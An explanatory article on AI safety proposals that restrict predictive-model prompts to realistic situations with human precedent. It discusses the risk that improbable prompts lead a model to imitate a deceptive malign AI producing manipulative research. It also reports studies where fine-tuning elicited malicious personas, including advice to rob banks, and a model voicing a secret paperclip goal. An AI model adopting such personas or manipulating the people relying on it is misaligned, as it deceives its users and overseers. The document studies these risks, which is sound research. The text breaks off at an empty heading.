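# Restricting imitator prompts to realistic contexts with real human precedent

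## How a prompt selects the author a model imitates

Restricting imitator prompts is a family of AI safety proposals for predictive models, which are trained only to predict what comes next in data collected from the world. Language models before any further training are one example. Given the opening of a document, a predictive model can act as an imitator, writing the rest much as some person would have. People can also give it an opening that nobody has ever been in a position to write, such as the first lines of a research paper from 2050. The proposals would rule out such openings and keep the model to situations with human precedent, where real people have been in similar circumstances and left a record of what they did. Supporters regard that record as the main reason to expect safe behaviour from an imitator. Critics doubt that anyone can enforce the limit, and they point out that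 it would forbid some of the requests most worth making.

Both camps need an account of how a prompt, the text a user supplies, settles whose writing comes back.

### Predicting the next word

Language models handle text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers feed the model real text, have it assign a probability to every possible next token, and adjust it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this across an enormous collection of documents. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

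Predicting text well requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. A model that cannot multiply will predict the rest badly. Predicting fiction and argument requires understanding people. In another example, a model completes a story about David, whose former colleague Linda wants his recommendation for a job that he secretly wants himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants, and of what the story's author is trying to do.

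To continue a text plausibly, a model needs a sense of its author, even when the text doesn't identify one. *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of a half-finished product review in which someone describes six weeks with a new moisturizer. To finish it plausibly, a model needs a sense of who is writing and in what mood. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows why training favours such inferences, using a small experiment with artificial short texts that each contain two factual claims. When the first claim is false, the second tends to be false too, as it would with a careless or dishonest speaker. Inferring early whether a text is truthful helps a model predict the second claim, so training favours that inference. The toy model came to represent true and false texts in a way that a simple linear rule can separate, as full-sized language models do.

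### Conditioning on a prompt

Conditioning means giving a model evidence, usually a prompt, and sampling from its predictions of what follows. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe the model as reasoning backwards from the prompt to the states of the world that would most likely have produced it, then predicting what else those states would produce. Evidence about a later time can change the estimate of an earlier one. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

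The conclusion also depends on what information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a report that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to be near family, while one with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

For text, the unknown that matters most is usually the author. Let x be the prompt, y a continuation, and a a possible author together with the circumstances of writing. An ideal predictor then follows

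An imitator model continues a prompt x with text y with probability P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(y | x, a), which is a weighted average over the possible authors a of the prompt. Each author's weight, P(a | x), is proportional to P(a) × P(x | a), where P(a) is the author's probability before seeing the prompt and P(x | a) is the probability that this author would write it.

An ideal predictor's forecast of the continuation is a weighted average of what every possible author would write next. Each author's weight is proportional to how common such authors are, multiplied by how likely one of them would be to write exactly this prompt. In practice, one kind of author soon dominates the average, because each new sentence is further evidence about who is writing. A real model may approximate this result with a quite different computation.

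The formula weights continuations by how likely they are, not by how good they are. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that calls for a great many paperclips, which leads to a person buying a lot of them at a shop because that is the likely way for it to happen. Another prompt in the essay introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. A strong enough predictor would infer a society that has had time to see the asteroid coming, and even the hour at which the broadcast would have to go out before communications failed.

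Good evidence now shows that real models can infer a great deal about authors from text alone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading models a single passage, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 never-published anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of none of the 91 stories by authors unknown to it. These were finished assistants answering a direct question, so the results show that the information is available to a model, but not how much it shapes ordinary continuations.

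Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, provides evidence that the inferred author shapes a model's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues also count it as a form of conditioning. Marks and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned on examples that used archaic names for birds. The model then gave the number of US states as 38, which was right for the 1880s. The examples contained nothing about states, so the model had generalised from old-fashioned vocabulary to imitating an old-fashioned speaker.

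### Observations and facts

A prompt can only supply text. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the output of a camera, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become web pages and then training data. A predictor of camera images can condition on the camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, since a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, prompting a model with a page that claims to be a proof does not condition it on the page being a proof.

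*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the distinction to training data: the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" on a web page is evidence of little more than that someone wrote it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, language models reproduce falsehoods that are common among people. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this as consistent with a training objective that has no built-in preference for truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes automatically turning raw statements, some of them false, into valid ones before training, a step that ordinary imitators lack.

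An early example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how strongly a prompt can steer the choice of author, and the limits of that steering. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The model wrote a short essay saying that no single solution exists. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. This time the model wrote that the report presents a full solution and began to outline one.

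Invented figures show how a label could do that. Suppose that for every researcher who has worked out a serious attempt at the problem, 99 people merely comment on it. Suppose also that the title appears on 1 in 100 of the researchers' documents and 1 in 1,000 of the commentators'. Given the title alone, the odds are still about 10 to 1 that a commentator is writing. Now suppose that, among documents with that title, the institute's label appears on 1 in 10 of the researchers' and 1 in 1,000 of the commentators'. The label is then 100 times as likely on a researcher's document as on a commentator's (a likelihood ratio of 100), so the odds become about 10 to 1 for a researcher. Neither group includes anyone who has solved the problem, because nobody had, so the label makes a confident attempt more likely but cannot make it succeed.

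The evidence is thin, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each prompt once, with the model set to always choose the most probable token, and they do not know whether the second text was the best the model could produce. The model had also been trained on human feedback, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of today's leading language models as similar hybrids of reinforcement learning and prediction. When Hubinger and colleagues tried some of the prompts on the purely predictive version, it mostly repeated itself, though it too seemed not to predict a real solution under that title. They also withdrew an earlier example, in which using a future date instead of the institute's name improved the answer, after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

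More evidence in the prompt can narrow the range of authors the model might imitate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest including news coverage, signed endorsements by experts, and a publication date other than April 1st. They also suggest training models on text that includes its date and web address. But a date is also something the model observes, and someone can fake or mislabel it.

### The safety argument

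The case for the safety of imitators is short:

1. An accurate imitator does any given thing about as often as the people it imitates would do it.
2. Those people almost never do anything catastrophic.
3. So an accurate imitator almost never does anything catastrophic.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would then accept everyone's death. A system that did both would be easy to tell from a person, and training pushes hard against such obvious errors. An earlier theorem makes the first premise precise. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved for one kind of imitator that if an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability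 under the imitator has an upper bound.

The argument carries two provisos: the imitator must predict people accurately, and there must be people there to predict.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting text accurately can take more ability than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply primes, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor each number, which is far harder. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding ability beyond that of the people who wrote the text. One reader replied in the discussion that rewarding an ability does not mean existing kinds of model can acquire it, and that text capable of manipulating people into surrendering the world would still be a prediction error, because none of the sources would have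 written it. This reply seems right, but it does not refute the claim that training rewards such ability. If a model has skills that none of its authors had, a prompt that selects an ordinary author will not bring them out, so users will be tempted to describe an extraordinary one.

The argument therefore depends more on the other proviso. No human has taken total control of humanity, but none has had the means to, so history is little evidence of what people would do with them. The evidence for the second premise comes from situations that people have actually been in. Hubinger and colleagues think text written only by humans is likely to be fairly safe to imitate, even when those humans are rare, but they don't think the same of text by AI systems. A model's accuracy is largely up to its developers, while whoever writes the prompt determines whether the text it is asked to continue has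 a human author.

### Four prompts

Each of these prompts is the opening of a document that the model would have to continue:

- (A) A statistician's review, written this year, of a clinical trial.
- (B) The final report of a leading research team that has had five years to work on one problem.
- (C) A journal article dated 2050.
- (D) A report by an author smarter than any human.

Many real people have written in the situation Prompt A describes, because statisticians review trials all the time. Their reviews are also distinctive. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer of 78% of a set of *Nature* journal reviews published after its training ended.

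Prompt B describes a kind of event that happens, though perhaps never to this team or on this problem. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a smaller version, in which the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and the model describes the outcome one year on. The model has to estimate everything the researcher learned during that year. When the project lasts five years and the problem is hard, the model has to estimate discoveries that nobody has made, though the researchers are real people whose work habits are on record.

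Nobody has written prompt C, so the model may either forecast the science of 2050 or imitate a present-day writer pretending to write from then. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the models they tested mostly imitated present-day writers. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the present even when instructed to write from the future. An earlier version often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, though the same article could fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100.

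Prompt D excludes every human author by definition, and a similar prompt has been proposed for real use. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* suggests that, at the limit of capability, people could simulate a superhuman researcher to work on AI safety. The model could harmlessly treat such a prompt as fiction. Cohen and Hutter argue that when a model continues a story about a superintelligence, the author it imitates is still a human novelist, who can describe a conquest of the story's world but has no plan that would work in the real one. A user who wants better-than-human research has to rule out that reading by adding evidence that the superhuman author is real. The more such evidence the prompt contains, the more weight the model can give to the hidden-AI explanation, the hypothesis that a powerful AI wrote or arranged the text.

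Safety researchers have proposed three restrictions. A realistic-context rule would allow only prompts describing a situation that could plausibly occur in the world the training data came from. A probability limit would reject any prompt to which the model assigns too low a probability. Under cognitive emulation, developers would build AI that reaches its answers through humanlike reasoning steps, so that people could predict its limits from their experience with human reasoners. Because this approach restricts how the AI reaches an answer, it would apply even to prompt A.

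## Why a prompt no person could have written is a risk

A predictive model has to continue any prompt it receives, and it does so by inferring the prompt's most likely source. If no person could have written the prompt, only unlikely sources remain, and the least unlikely of them shapes the answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider several: a joke or a story, a made-up prompt, the model's own earlier output, a simulation, and a powerful AI that deceives its readers. Some of these would only make the answer useless, but the deceptive AI could make it dangerous.

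### Explanations that spoil the answer

A model might be prompted with the title page of a definitive textbook on AI alignment, complete with endorsements. That page could come from a serious book or an April Fools' joke, and if the model treats it as a joke, it will write a parody. Similarly, a video clip that subtly breaks the laws of physics probably comes from an animated film, so a model may continue it as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues expect that supplying more evidence will usually rule out fiction.

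A model may also recognise that a prompt is made up. Many web pages show prompts that people wrote to test or question language models, so this explanation is fairly likely from the start. If the model settles on it, the natural continuation is more of the prompt, and a user who wanted a research paper gets a longer request for one. Developers could train a second model to reject prompts that look artificial. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to make. For example, a genuine page from the future might give the prime factors of a number that nobody has yet factored. The model could check them by multiplying, but no prompt writer could supply them, and their absence might reveal that the prompt is artificial. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about a model that can tell it is reading a prompt but still predicts what would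 have followed if the document were real.

The model's own output may pose this risk, because most of what a model reads during a long answer is its own writing. If the model recognizes the text as its own, any continuation becomes a correct prediction, because the model is predicting itself. Nothing then ties the answer to human behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues still rate this as a minor problem, as they do fiction and made-up prompts. A model with these faults is not very useful, so developers have commercial reasons to fix them.

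### The hidden-AI explanation

A chess example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why better AI makes the problem worse. Suppose a prompt contains the record of an exceptionally strong game. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that two exceptional people had played it. By 2022, the same moves, if strong enough, would almost certainly have come from a machine, because machines that could play that well existed by then.

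The same shift can happen with research papers. As AI systems improve, asking for an unusually good paper makes an AI author more probable. The growing amount of AI text on the web also makes an AI author more probable before the model has read the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of this in GPT-3.5. Given the heading "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article that ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name directly under the heading, it gave a human one, Sophia. This is weak evidence, because training on human feedback may have inclined the model to present itself as an AI, and the same prompts later gave different text.

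A prompt that implies an AI author is dangerous when the likeliest such author is deceptive. Suppose a prompt shows that a complete solution to the alignment problem appeared within a year. People are very unlikely to manage that. A malign AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, could more easily publish a document that passes for a solution and manipulates whoever relies on it. If the model assigns this hidden-AI explanation a higher probability than human authorship, it will output its best prediction of the manipulative document. This can happen even if no malign AI exists, as long as the model assigns some probability to one.

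The model does not have to be superintelligent to pose this risk. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and hundreds of such researchers could be a serious danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a novelist can describe a conquest without having a plan that would work. This is a fair reply for a model of modest ability, but it weakens as models improve, because a better predictor makes a better guess at the plan.

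### The odds, and a floor on safe prompts

The size of the risk depends on two probabilities. Let h be the weight the model gives, before reading the prompt, to a hidden AI that could fake any evidence. Let p be the probability that people alone would have produced the evidence in the prompt. An AI that can fake anything, and knows what evidence users will ask about, can make that evidence appear with probability close to 1. When h is small, the chance that the hidden AI is behind the prompt is therefore

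h / (h + p).

Suppose the model gives the hidden AI a 1 in a million chance. The table shows what happens as the prompt becomes less plausible for people. It also gives p in bits, where each bit halves the probability, so 1 in 32 is 5 bits.

| Probability that people would produce the evidence | Bits of improbability | Chance that a hidden AI is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.01% |
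| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 29.9 | 99.9% |

The hidden AI has the same low prior probability in every row. Its probability rises only because people are less likely to write each successive prompt, while the AI is equally likely to produce any of them.

This sets a minimum probability for a safe prompt. To keep the chance of a hidden AI below a tolerated risk r, p has to be at least about h / r. If h is 1 in a million and r is 1%, the minimum is 1 in 10,000. In bits, the hidden AI's improbability under the model is 19.9 and the tolerated risk is 6.6, so the prompt's improbability can be at most the difference, 13.3. That limit falls to 10 bits if the user accepts only a 1 in 1,000 risk, and to zero at 1 in a million. Hubinger and colleagues put the minimum at h itself, the third row of the table, and would expect the model to produce the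 hidden AI's text below it. A careful user would have to stay well above h.

The calculation assumes perfect faking, and Hubinger and colleagues note that the floor falls if the AI is less likely to arrange the evidence. If it would arrange it only 1 time in 1,000, the 1% floor drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million.

This also explains why ordinary prompts are safe, even though any particular page of text is extremely improbable. A hidden AI has no more reason than a statistician to choose the exact words of a routine trial review, so those words are about equally improbable whichever of them wrote it. A prompt's improbability favors the hidden-AI explanation only to the extent that the prompt would be more probable if an AI had written it. The prompt's total probability still gives a cruder guarantee against bad continuations of every kind.

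Similarly, p has to include every way people could have produced the evidence, even ways the prompt doesn't mention. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model asked to continue astonishingly good research might infer that the whole field was further along. If that is a fairly natural explanation for the research, it limits how strange the model's predictions can get.

The weakest part of the calculation is h, because nobody knows its value. It is the model's estimate, not the user's, and uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing could alone make it quite high by the time anyone builds a predictor this capable. If h were 1 in 1,000, a 1% limit on risk would allow only prompts that people had at least about a 1 in 10 chance of producing, which is little more than 3 bits. The user's estimate of p can also differ from the model's. A user may consider nuclear war a fairly ordinary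 condition to add, while a model that predicts international politics well gives it almost no chance.

### Moving the floor

A prompt can make AI authors less likely by describing a world where AI is hard to build. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a natural disaster at the factories that make chips, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. These conditions reduce the chance that someone builds a malign AI later in the story. They don't rule out one that already exists when the story begins, since it could have faked the reports of the disaster. Prompts set in the future face both possibilities, so they can't be as improbable before a malign AI becomes the more likely author.

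Developers could instead train a model only on data from before some date and ask it about the period just after. The floor would then depend on the probability a model would have given to a hidden AI at that time, which is presumably lower. But developers would have to give up all the later data.

That would not help if a model gives some weight to the idea that its training data comes from a simulated world, whose operators could change anything in it at any moment. A future malign AI might even run such simulations to influence the model's predictions. Whatever a prompt shows could also happen in a simulation, and lucky coincidences are easier to explain there, so this possibility sets a separate minimum on the risk. Real models may give it no weight. Hubinger and colleagues hope for a model with one fixed, physical account of how people collected its data, but they think being confident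 of this would probably require looking inside the model.

The risk can also grow with the number of prompts. If each carries an independent 1% chance of a hidden AI, a user should expect to encounter one about once every 100 prompts. The chances aren't independent if the model's predictions already fix whether such an AI exists, in which case either all the prompts are safe or none are. Feeding answers into later prompts is worse, because a year's worth of research is plausible after a year's work but much less likely to appear overnight, as the next prompt would imply. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer many separate prompts, each fairly probable, to one long chain.

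### Wentworth's limit on what imitation can buy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reached a similar limit in 2022 from a different starting point. He considered asking a model for one of his own blog posts from 2050, hoping to get alignment research that nobody had yet done. A model that predicts badly that far ahead will return something useless, while one that predicts well may predict an AI takeover before 2050 and return what that AI would write under his name. The request works only at levels of predictive ability between these two failures, and nobody knows whether that range is wide enough to be useful.

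He measures the problem in bits. If a model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI, then predicting a world that survives means selecting an outcome with 5 bits of improbability, which might be manageable. If the chance is about 1 in a million, the request needs 20 bits, and the explanations for survival start to include an asteroid strike, a nuclear war that ends technical progress, alien intervention, and even time travel. Almost none of these worlds contain researchers working as usual.

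Suppose, for illustration, that 1 future in a million avoids an AI takeover, but only 1 in 100 million avoids it because researchers solved the problem. A model conditioned only on there being no takeover will put about 99% of its weight on other explanations. Most of these are not malign, unlike in the hidden-AI problem, but they can still keep the model from producing useful research. For example, few research papers would be written just after an asteroid strike.

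This happens because a prompt can only select among worlds to which the model already assigns some probability. Actually simulating researchers in a stable environment would avoid the problem, because the simulation could leave out the takeover. Wentworth thought that editing a model's internals might one day achieve something similar, though the editor would have to specify the world in detail to rule out strange explanations.

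One reader objected that a condition can be improbable without being difficult for the model. A month of specified weather, with an even chance of rain each day, is about as improbable as the last row of the table, yet it asks nothing unusual of the model and gives it no reason to suspect an AI. The reader then suggested a useful version, in which plausible local weather changes turnout in key districts and elects politicians who favour very tight regulation of AI. Because the weather now serves a purpose, the model might suspect that an AI had engineered it, as the reader acknowledged. The condition helps only if it lowers the model's weight on a malign AI faster than it makes the world as a whole improbable.

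Another reader proposed having the simulated researcher live the same day over and over, with a written record of all their earlier work, so that the story never reaches the dangerous future. But the record grows, and decades of a researcher's own unpublished notes are the kind of improbable evidence that Hubinger and colleagues warn about. The proposal removes the risk of an AI that someone builds later, but it makes it seem more likely that one already exists.

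Wentworth thought that prompting for alignment research would be the right thing to do if human-level AI arrived next month and nobody could delay its release. He recommended starting with prompts set in the very near future and reading the results before going further. But he thought the approach probably works only when humanity is already fairly close to solving the problem.

### Evidence that slight cues change the author

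These arguments assume that a model's estimate of the author controls what it writes, and that small clues can change that estimate. The best evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the clue is a set of training examples.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic ways on general questions unrelated to code, most strongly in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one open model. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code with an educational framing, so the effect apparently depended on what the code suggested about its writer as well as on the flaws in the code.

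OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other material in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then gave the resulting models 44 test prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced such behaviour, but training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

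They also looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. In ordinary web text, the strongest one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. So fine-tuning seems to have selected a kind of character the model had already learned from human writing. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the misbehaviour to 0.1%, which suggests that the choice of character is easy to change in either direction.

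Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they amplified single features, as many as 62% of answers were misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the text that best accounted for these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The model trained on archaic bird names came from another 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. Marks and colleagues also describe a model from that study that learned to speak like the good Terminator of the second film. When told in the prompt that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator.

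Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, explain such results with an account they call persona selection. In pre-training, a model learns a distribution over characters. Each later training example counts as evidence about which character the assistant is, raising the weight of characters who would have given that answer. This is the same weighted average over possible authors, except that training examples set the weights instead of a prompt. Persona selection explains why a model can learn to write the same insecure code without becoming malicious if the user's request in each training example explicitly asks for it, since obeying such a request is little evidence about character. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the account is complete, and they think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict version, in which fine-tuning is only conditioning.

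The clues can be very hard for people to spot. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small training sets, of about 150 examples each, that read like normal data but changed a model's behaviour elsewhere. The search found 6,575 of them across eight behaviours. One behaviour was answering as if from the 19th century, and 85% of the sets that caused it in the original small model also caused it in all five other models tested. When machine-learning researchers read a sample of the sets, 63% of their picks were behaviours the data caused, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

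These training sets came from a deliberate search, so we can infer little from the count about how often ordinary data has such effects. The changes were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. They also mention explanations other than persona selection, which attribute such side effects to ordinary learning from data or to the geometry of a model's internal representations.

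More natural material can have the same kind of effect, though. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned a model on right-leaning or left-leaning answers to 200 dry economics questions. Its views shifted in the same direction on subjects far removed from economics. This spread may even follow a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often five models showed a trained-in persona inside and outside the subject of their training. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates fell on roughly the same line for every model.

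None of this involves a powerful AI author. The closest case is an experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal of making paperclips, then gave the user a harmless answer. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The model seems to have played a familiar character from human writing.

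Models can produce a sinister AI when a prompt calls for one. But the one in this experiment was a cliché with no plan, much closer to Cohen and Hutter's novelist than to the manipulative superintelligence of the odds calculation. The experiment also gave the model a secret goal to complete. Neither it nor the fine-tuning studies tested whether a merely improbable prompt leads a model to imitate an AI author. The value of h for a real model remains a guess. It may depend partly on what people publish. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which extra descriptions of malign AI behaviour in the pre-training data made the assistant behave worse, and extra descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better.

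### When the author really is human

Another worry applies even if the model always imitates a person perfectly. People may behave badly in extreme situations, and a faithful imitation would then behave badly too.

The post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes that imitations of people could keep anyone from building dangerous AI. Developers would put a group of contented, cooperative people in a house with a computer, record how they respond to what appears on the screen, and train an imitator on the record. They would then run a great many copies of it, much faster than any person can think. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, agreed with another commenter that humans, and therefore imitations of them, might not be safe in unusual circumstances, though he thought the proposal worth investigating.

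The post's author argued that operators would keep control of the copies and could offer them incentives, and that small errors in copying human values would not produce something indifferent to human life. The author also argued that the imitator only has to predict people in the situations it will face. If its job is to look at a video and report anything suspicious, it never has to predict how the same people would act if put in charge of espionage.

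That last reply is a good one in the case of the person watching videos. It is much weaker for the system as a whole, because nobody has ever belonged to a vast, high-speed workforce with the job of preventing dangerous AI everywhere. The imitator has no record of anyone in that position to copy, and even a perfect prediction might be of someone whom power or isolation had changed. The defence works only as long as the tasks stay within ordinary human experience, and realistic-context rules try to keep them there.

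Hubinger and colleagues describe a situation that becomes extreme without anyone intending it. Someone could run a company by having a model continue an interview with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. After enough questions about the company's daily business, the simulated Gates might realise that his answers were running it and conclude that he was in a simulation. The researchers cannot say how he would react, and no real executive's behaviour would help predict it. They suggest conditions that are plausible in the real world and would not make the simulated person suspicious.

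This advice conflicts with some of their own ideas for keeping AI authors out. If the prompt describes a nuclear war that set civilisation back, a new AI is less likely, but every researcher the model imitates is a survivor working in conditions no alignment researcher has experienced.

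## What counts as a realistic context with human precedent

The prompt about researchers who survive a nuclear war is realistic in the sense that such a war could happen, but it has no human precedent. A situation can also have precedent without being realistic. Medieval monks left many chronicles of the Black Death, but nobody alive today could write one as a survivor. Most restrictions on prompts would require both realism and precedent, and precedent is harder to define.

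### Five meanings of precedent

People who say that a prompt has precedent could mean any of these:

- Exact match: someone has been in this very situation.
- Similar case: someone has been in a situation of the same kind.
- Human ability: some person could do the task, whether or not anyone has.
- Data coverage: the training data contains plenty of text close to the prompt.
- Normality: the person whom the model imitates would find the situation ordinary.

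The four example prompts separate these meanings.

| | A: review of a new trial | B: report after five years' research | C: article dated 2050 | D: report by a superhuman author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No | No | No |
| Similar case | Yes | Yes | Only if the date doesn't matter | No |
| Human ability | Yes | Depends on the problem | Not today | No |
| Data coverage | Good | Thin | Good for articles, none for 2050 | Good for fiction, none for fact |
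| Normality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Prompt C passes the normality test easily, because 2050 would seem ordinary to a scientist living then, but there is no record of how that scientist behaves. Prompt D resembles a good deal of existing text, since novelists have written about superhuman minds for decades, but no author with such a mind has ever existed. By contrast, parents settle quarrels between their children every day, but hardly anyone writes down what they said, so an imitator has less to go on than the number of real cases would suggest.

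Each meaning of precedent protects against a different failure. Data coverage matters for accuracy, because a model predicts people best in situations where it has seen many of them. Similar cases support the claim that people in this position rarely do anything terrible. Human ability matters for the hidden-AI explanation, since text that no person could write must have come from something else. Ability alone isn't enough, because a person might be able to do something but be so unlikely to do it that the prompt falls below the safe floor. Normality guards against imitating someone who is frightened, corrupted by power, or convinced that they are in a simulation. An exact match would meet all of these requirements, but no useful prompt has one.

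Developers can add training data that covers situations without human precedent. For example, Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI characters. Such stories could give a model a good example to follow, but they provide no evidence of how people would behave, because no one has lived through the events in them.

### The reference class problem

Much depends on what "the same kind" means in the definition of a similar case. Every situation is new if it is described in full detail, since nobody has reviewed this trial on this day before, but a loose enough description makes even prompt D familiar, as "someone writes a report". Whoever writes the rule has to choose a description between these extremes by deciding which features count.

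Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when an event fits several categories and its probability depends on which one a person uses. Many regard it as a fatal objection to frequentism, which defines a probability as how often something happens within a class of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that rival accounts, including the one that defines probabilities as degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. So developers can't avoid the problem by treating a model's probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies among past cases.

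*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the reference class problem with life insurance. To estimate the chance that a customer named Alice will die within a year, an insurer looks at similar past customers. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer must include people who differ from her, and different groupings give different death rates. In another example, 99% of the people at a rodeo got in without paying, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The data support three different estimates of the chance that he got in without paying and do not settle which is right.

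Roth and Tolbert argue that training a model does not remove the difficulty, because training amounts to finding such groupings automatically. As evidence, they note that equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions about the same person.

They are more optimistic about large numbers of predictions. If two models disagree about many people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one model is wrong, and its developers can correct it. The same method could improve a rule for common prompts. Developers could compare thousands of imitated trial reviews with real ones and learn which features of the situation change what statisticians write. The method doesn't work for prompts without precedent, because there are no recorded outcomes to settle a disagreement.

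Courts in countries such as England and the United States have long faced this problem, because they must follow earlier decisions when the facts are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable. That decision could be a precedent about drinks, about things people consume, about articles people use, or about anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. All four are accurate, and each covers more cases than the one before.

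In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a 2018 paper on legal precedent, Schauer argues that no amount of study will reveal the correct description of a case. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so Schauer thinks judges make cases alike by deciding which similarities matter.

Declaring two cases alike works better for courts than for imitators. A court's decision helps to make the law, so judges who treat two cases as alike make them alike for legal purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this practical authority and contrasts it with theoretical authority, which an earlier decision has when the circumstances in which judges made it are a good reason to think it correct. A precedent for an imitator has only theoretical authority, as evidence about what people do. A developer can't make the model behave the same way in two situations by declaring them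 alike. The features that count are those that would change people's behaviour, and identifying them is a question of fact, even when nobody has the data to answer it.

A court can decline to follow a precedent by pointing to a difference that the earlier ruling didn't mention, as long as the new, narrower rule would still have produced the earlier result. Someone reviewing prompts could usefully do the same, rejecting a prompt because of an unforeseen feature and adding an exception for that feature to the rule, while checking that the rule still allows clear cases such as prompt A.

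The person who reviews a prompt for human precedent should not be the person who wants its answer. *Flexible Legal Similarity*, a blog post, reports two experiments in which students, including some law students, read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination case. The article cited an earlier case as a precedent. Students were more likely to find the earlier case analogous when its outcome supported their own policy views. A team that wants a research result will probably show the same bias when it looks for precedents for its prompt.

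### Four hard cases

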